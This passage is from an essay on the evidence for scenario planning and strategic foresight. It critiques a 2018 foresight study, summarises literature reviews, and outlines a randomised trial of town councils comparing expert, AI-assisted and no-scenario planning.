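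The effect of **survivorship** is harder to judge because the researchers couldn't find profit figures for 13 of the 83 companies. Some may have failed, and others may have been bought or not have been in the database. The true benefit of foresight is larger than the study found if the missing companies were mostly badly prepared ones that went bankrupt, but smaller if they were vigilant ones that bet on the wrong future.

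**Self-reporting** affects the other half of the data, because the researchers sought out a manager who knew about the company's foresight, and that manager may be rating their own work. The profit figures came from a financial database, so they don't have this weakness. The researchers also looked for signs of good foresight in ten vigilant companies that had risen or stayed at the top, and signs of bad foresight in five others that had fallen or stayed at the bottom. They already knew how each company had done and chose only those that fitted the theory, so this part of the study could hardly have contradicted it.

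Even if the link is real, the study provides little evidence about scenarios. The published questionnaire covers information sources, networks, company culture and links between departments, but none of its items mentions scenarios, so a company could score well without having written one.

In *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (2024), a presentation that also lists his consultancy, Rohrbeck says that prepared organisations are financially more successful and cites the 2018 study as the test of this claim. Kum worked for the consultancy Deloitte, where he helped clients set up trend scouting and scenario analysis. These interests are a good reason to want a larger study by somebody else, though they don't make the figures wrong.

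### What reviews of scenario planning found

Reviews of the wider literature don't fill this gap. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that most publications explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but few use a robust or standard way of showing how its recommended features produce results. The European Environment Agency's review collected 52 evaluations but still found a shortage of research on how scenarios influence policy. Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing a 2023 review of reviews, describe the evidence on whether scenario planning reduces bias as "mixed".

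Scenario planning has not been proven to work, so AI-assisted planning has no proven standard to meet. If a study found that AI-written scenarios were as good as a workshop's, we still wouldn't know whether either was better than a forecast and a long conversation. The lack of proof doesn't show that scenario planning fails. It is what you would expect if most people who write about the method also practise it, and if its results take ten years to arrive.

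### A trial that would answer the question

A randomised trial could separate the effect of scenarios from the effect of the kind of company that chooses to use them. It would need many comparable organisations facing similar decisions, such as town councils that must replace vehicles, build flood defences or plan care homes.

1. **Assign the councils at random** to three groups. One gets scenarios from an expert workshop. Another gets the same number of scenarios, chosen by its managers and software from a set of thousands. The third gets no scenarios, but spends the same amount of time discussing an ordinary forecast. Without that discussion, nobody could tell whether scenarios helped or whether the councils just benefited from a day of thinking.
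2. **Record the decision.** Before and after the exercise, each council writes down its preferred plan, its reasons and the odds it gives to a few broad outcomes.
3. **Save the scenarios** in a public archive with a date, so that nobody can improve them later.
4. **Score the results** after two, five and ten years. Judges who don't know which group a council was in work out how much worse its plan did than the best plan it could have chosen. They also check its odds against events, and list the developments that mattered most to see which of the saved sets contained them.
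5. **Count every council** that entered, including those that merged, ran out of money or ignored the scenarios. Otherwise survivorship would creep back in.

The trial would have to be large, because luck has a big effect on how plans turn out. Suppose the councils' results have a standard deviation of £1 million and good scenarios improve the average result by £300,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference between two groups, the trial would need about 175 councils in each group, or 525 across all three groups. If the improvement were £500,000, a total of about 190 would be enough.

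More councils wouldn't remove every kind of luck. If electricity stayed cheap for ten years, whichever group had bought the most electric buses would get the best results, even if it had ignored a serious risk. The trial should therefore include several kinds of decision in several countries, so that one price or one election doesn't determine the result. Even then, the cautious councils could look wasteful because the rare disaster they had planned for didn't happen within the ten years.

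By the time the ten-year results arrived, the language models in the trial would also be long out of date. Researchers couldn't replace them with newer models, because those would have learned from text about those ten years. They could reduce the problem by starting a new round every year or two and by including decisions with quicker results, such as two-year energy contracts.
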